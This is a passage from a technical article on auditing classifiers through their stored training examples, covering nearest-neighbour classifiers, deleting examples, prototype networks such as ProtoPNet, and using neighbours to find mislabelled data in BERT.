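Di Salvo and colleagues conclude that WANN outperforms the linear methods. It does beat the ordinary loss whenever some labels are wrong, but when 40 percent of them are wrong, the best alternatives do better than WANN. The comparison somewhat favors those alternatives, because nobody would know in advance which of the 13 to choose. WANN's advantage is clearest on small datasets. With 50 images per class and 60 percent of the labels flipped at random, it scored 93 percent, while the best linear method scored 85 percent.

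Deletion takes slightly more work in WANN than in a plain vote. Each stored example helps set the reliability scores of the examples around it, so the auditor must recompute those scores after deleting it. This is still exact and needs no training. To save space, Di Salvo and colleagues can optionally compress the features with a projection fitted to the stored examples and their labels. The auditor would then also have to refit the projection after a deletion.

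### What a deletion leaves in the encoder

Deleting a photograph from the memory doesn't change the encoder, so if the encoder was trained on that photograph, its parameters may still reflect it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that removing an example's influence remains difficult in that case.

If the encoder never saw the photograph, deleting it from the memory removes it from the whole system, and the classifier then answers as it would have if the photograph had never existed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training encoders on public images and keeping private or disputed data only in the memory. Di Salvo and colleagues report that DINOv2's training data included none of the datasets in their quantitative experiments. Near copies of images from those datasets are harder to rule out among DINOv2's 142 million training images.

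An auditor shouldn't assume that DINOv2 never saw the ImageNet photographs in training, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as in-distribution for it. Even if it saw them, correcting a wrong label in the memory is an exact repair, because DINOv2 learned without labels and the label could affect the system only through the memory. Deleting an image that DINOv2 trained on is not exact, because the image may have affected the features of all the others. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated deletion on the 64 added classes, which came from a dataset chosen to have no overlap with ImageNet.

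Neither edit is exact if the encoder learned from both the photograph and its label, as is usually the case when the features come from a classifier trained on the audited dataset. The wrong label on image A might have led such an encoder to place small antelopes close to zebras. Even after A is removed, photographs of antelopes could still retrieve zebras.

An attacker could also poison the encoder's own training data, and those images would have no entry in the memory.

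Much of the benefit for auditors comes from freezing the encoder, whether or not the model stores its examples. A linear classifier on frozen features also has a well-defined removal effect. With an L2 penalty, its training loss has a single minimum, so refitting it without a photograph gives the same result every time. The RPS derivation assumes this setting. Refitting one layer takes longer than deleting a row from a database, but it takes far less compute than training an encoder. This approach would also keep most or all of the linear classifier's 2.7-point advantage on ImageNet. However, it can't provide a short list of stored examples that actually produced each answer.

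### Networks that compare parts of images

A prototype network stores only a selection of its training material, and it learns its encoder from the same dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and demonstrated it on photographs of 200 bird species. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. It has ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. For every prototype p_j, the network finds the closest patch vector v and turns the distance into a similarity:

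$$g_j(x) = \max_{v}\, \log \frac{\lVert v - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert v - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. A final linear layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the similarities. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

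Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Extra terms in the loss draw patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from the others. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, and finally refits the last layer. Every prototype is therefore the feature vector of a real patch, which the network can display.

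Chen and colleagues contrast this with explanations computed after training. They correctly write that ProtoPNet's comparisons are "actually used during classification". Nobody can claim the same for RPS on an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues also report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes.

The displayed photograph may matter less to a data auditor than it seems to, though. The whole training set shaped the prototype before the procedure replaced it with the nearest real patch. If that photograph had been missing, the next nearest patch would have taken its place, perhaps with almost the same vector. Photographs that supplied no prototype still helped train the convolutional layers. Removing a prototype from the finished network changes each logit by exactly the prototype's weight times its similarity, whereas retraining without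 the photograph could change every prototype.

### When real use still misleads

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that similarity between feature vectors can differ from similarity between images. In two experiments, they misled ProtoPNet's comparisons with crafted noise and with JPEG compression artefacts. So when the network pairs two bird heads, it may not have matched the shape or markings that a person would assume it did.

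Suppose most of the training photographs of one sparrow species came from a website that compresses its images heavily. A compressed photograph of another species might then match that sparrow's prototypes closely. The network would really have used the stored patch, but the auditor would be wrong about why it matched.

Crafted noise fools ordinary networks too, and ProtoPNet at least shows which patch it matched. That is a reasonable defense against the noise experiment but a weaker one against the JPEG experiment, because compressed images are common and an auditor can't tell from two patches whether compression affected the match. She could find out by saving the photograph at several compression levels and checking whether the similarities change.

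In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) offer a partial remedy by modifying prototype networks so that each prototype comes with several training patches instead of one. They report comparable accuracy. If all the patches have the same shade of blue, a person can guess that colour is what matters. This helps when a single patch could illustrate several things, but less with compression artefacts, which people may not notice in any number of patches. Patches with nothing visible in common would at least be a warning.

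Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the same weakness, since they also measure distance between feature vectors. Geirhos and colleagues show four randomly selected errors on ImageNet-A, with five neighbours for each. They find all the neighbours sensible, but not all the labels. Four errors are too few to show how often this happens.

### Reading an ordinary network through its neighbours

An auditor can also interpret an ordinary network by building a database from the network's own features. The network still makes the prediction, and the neighbours found in the database serve as a surrogate for the network.

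*Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) examines a network that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. For each code the network assigned, Schmaltz and Beam took the word that contributed most to it and found the nearest stored word vector from the training notes. As a test, they replaced the network's score for the new note with its score for the matched training note. Micro-F1, which combines precision and recall across codes, fell from 0.663 to 0.643 for the 50 most common codes and from 0.467 to 0.426 for all 8,921 codes.

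The method looks up matches only for codes the network has already assigned, so the swap can remove codes but not add them. The precision and recall figures therefore imply that about 92 percent of the assigned codes survived the swap in the smaller task and about 80 percent in the larger one. This is decent agreement but weak evidence about what the network relies on, because the substituted score also comes from the network and the matching vectors contain features it uses to compute its scores. Two similar notes would probably get similar scores even if neither had been in the training set.

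Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment with 1,666 training examples, removing the 10 percent that appeared most often as neighbours and retraining lowered BERT's performance by 4.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for random removal. They removed the same training examples for every test input, so the result shows only that frequently retrieved examples matter to the model overall. It does not establish their conclusion that a prediction for a specific test example is closely tied to its neighbours.

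Neighbours can also be used to decide what to test next. BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for a pair of sentences about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt. Its nearest training examples were mostly contradictions that mentioned colours. Rajani and colleagues then used LIME, which alters the input to find out which words matter, and it also identified the colour words.

They had more striking results with planted label errors. They flipped 10 percent of the labels, about 167, and then found the nearest training example for each sentence pair in a separate validation set. If that example's label differed from BERT's prediction for the pair, they flagged the training example. The flagged set contained about 122 flips and 23 false alarms, for a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73. Finding as many flips by training loss would have required checking about 65 percent of the data,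 or nearly 1,100 examples.

This is an important exception to the good results for training loss on time series. Checking a random 65 percent would have found 65 percent of the flips, so the loss ranking was only slightly better than chance. BERT had probably memorised most of the wrong labels. An auditor who suspects memorisation should try a neighbour check as well. Rajani and colleagues compared their neighbour check only with training loss, so it is unclear how RPS would have done.

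The neighbour check works because the single nearest neighbour and the network sometimes give different answers. If the nearest-neighbour rule had reproduced all of BERT's predictions, the check would have flagged nothing and been useless for this task.

### When the neighbours make the prediction

Rajani and colleagues also replace the network's answer with a weighted vote of the nearest training examples when the network's highest probability is below a threshold. On a dataset of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, with thresholds of about 0.95, this raised BERT's accuracy from 47.2 to 48.5 percent and RoBERTa's from 44.4 to 47.9 percent. On the other datasets it added at most half a percentage point.

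In such a system, the neighbours produce the answer only below the threshold, where an auditor can calculate how much deleting one would change the vote. Above the threshold, the network produces the answer, and the neighbours only offer an interpretation of it afterwards. An auditor would therefore need a record of which part of the system made each prediction.

Schmaltz and Beam tried a stricter rule, which accepts a code only if the network had correctly assigned it to the nearest matching training note. For the 50 common codes, precision rose from 0.765 to 0.784 and recall fell from 0.586 to 0.501. When they also required the match to be much closer than the alternatives, precision reached 0.871, but recall dropped to 0.208. Because the rule uses the stored labels, correcting one could change whether a code is accepted without any change to the network. Schmaltz and Beam intend the matches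 mainly to help a human reviewer.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, go further and replace the network's prediction in tasks where the output is a number. They point out that different layers give the same input different nearest neighbours, and that late layers can map distinct inputs to the same features. Their system therefore finds neighbours in several layers and, in each layer, estimates the output from those neighbours with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from known values at similar points. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

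Different layers of the original network can give different lists of neighbours, and someone explaining that network has no obvious reason to prefer one list. In a model that predicts from the neighbours, the choice of layers is part of the model, and its effect on accuracy can be measured. The neighbours' combined estimate also has to agree with the output, because it is the output. The encoder remains a problem if it learned from the audited data. Replacing the original network with a neighbour-based model also doesn't explain a mistake the original has already made, such as calling an antelope a deer.

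The table compares the methods on the three senses of faithfulness. "Nearest-neighbour approximation" means using neighbours only to interpret a network, and "nearest-neighbour classifier" means predicting by a vote among neighbours found with a frozen encoder.

| Method | Output agreement | Removal effect | Stored use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | Exact for the penalised or refitted model; needs measuring for the original network | Not guaranteed; some success with large groups of images, poor on random halves of the data | No |
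| Path kernel | Exact if the record covers every training step; approximate from checkpoints | Not guaranteed, since the terms are a ledger of one run; related scores beat RPS in deletion tests | No |
| Nearest-neighbour approximation | Needs measuring | Not guaranteed; some evidence for groups, little for single predictions | No |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Exact, because the vote is the output | Exact after a recount if the encoder never saw the example; otherwise exact only for the memory | Yes |
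| Prototype network | Exact as a sum over prototypes, not over all training examples | Needs retraining, because the training images also shaped the encoder | Yes, for the stored patches only |
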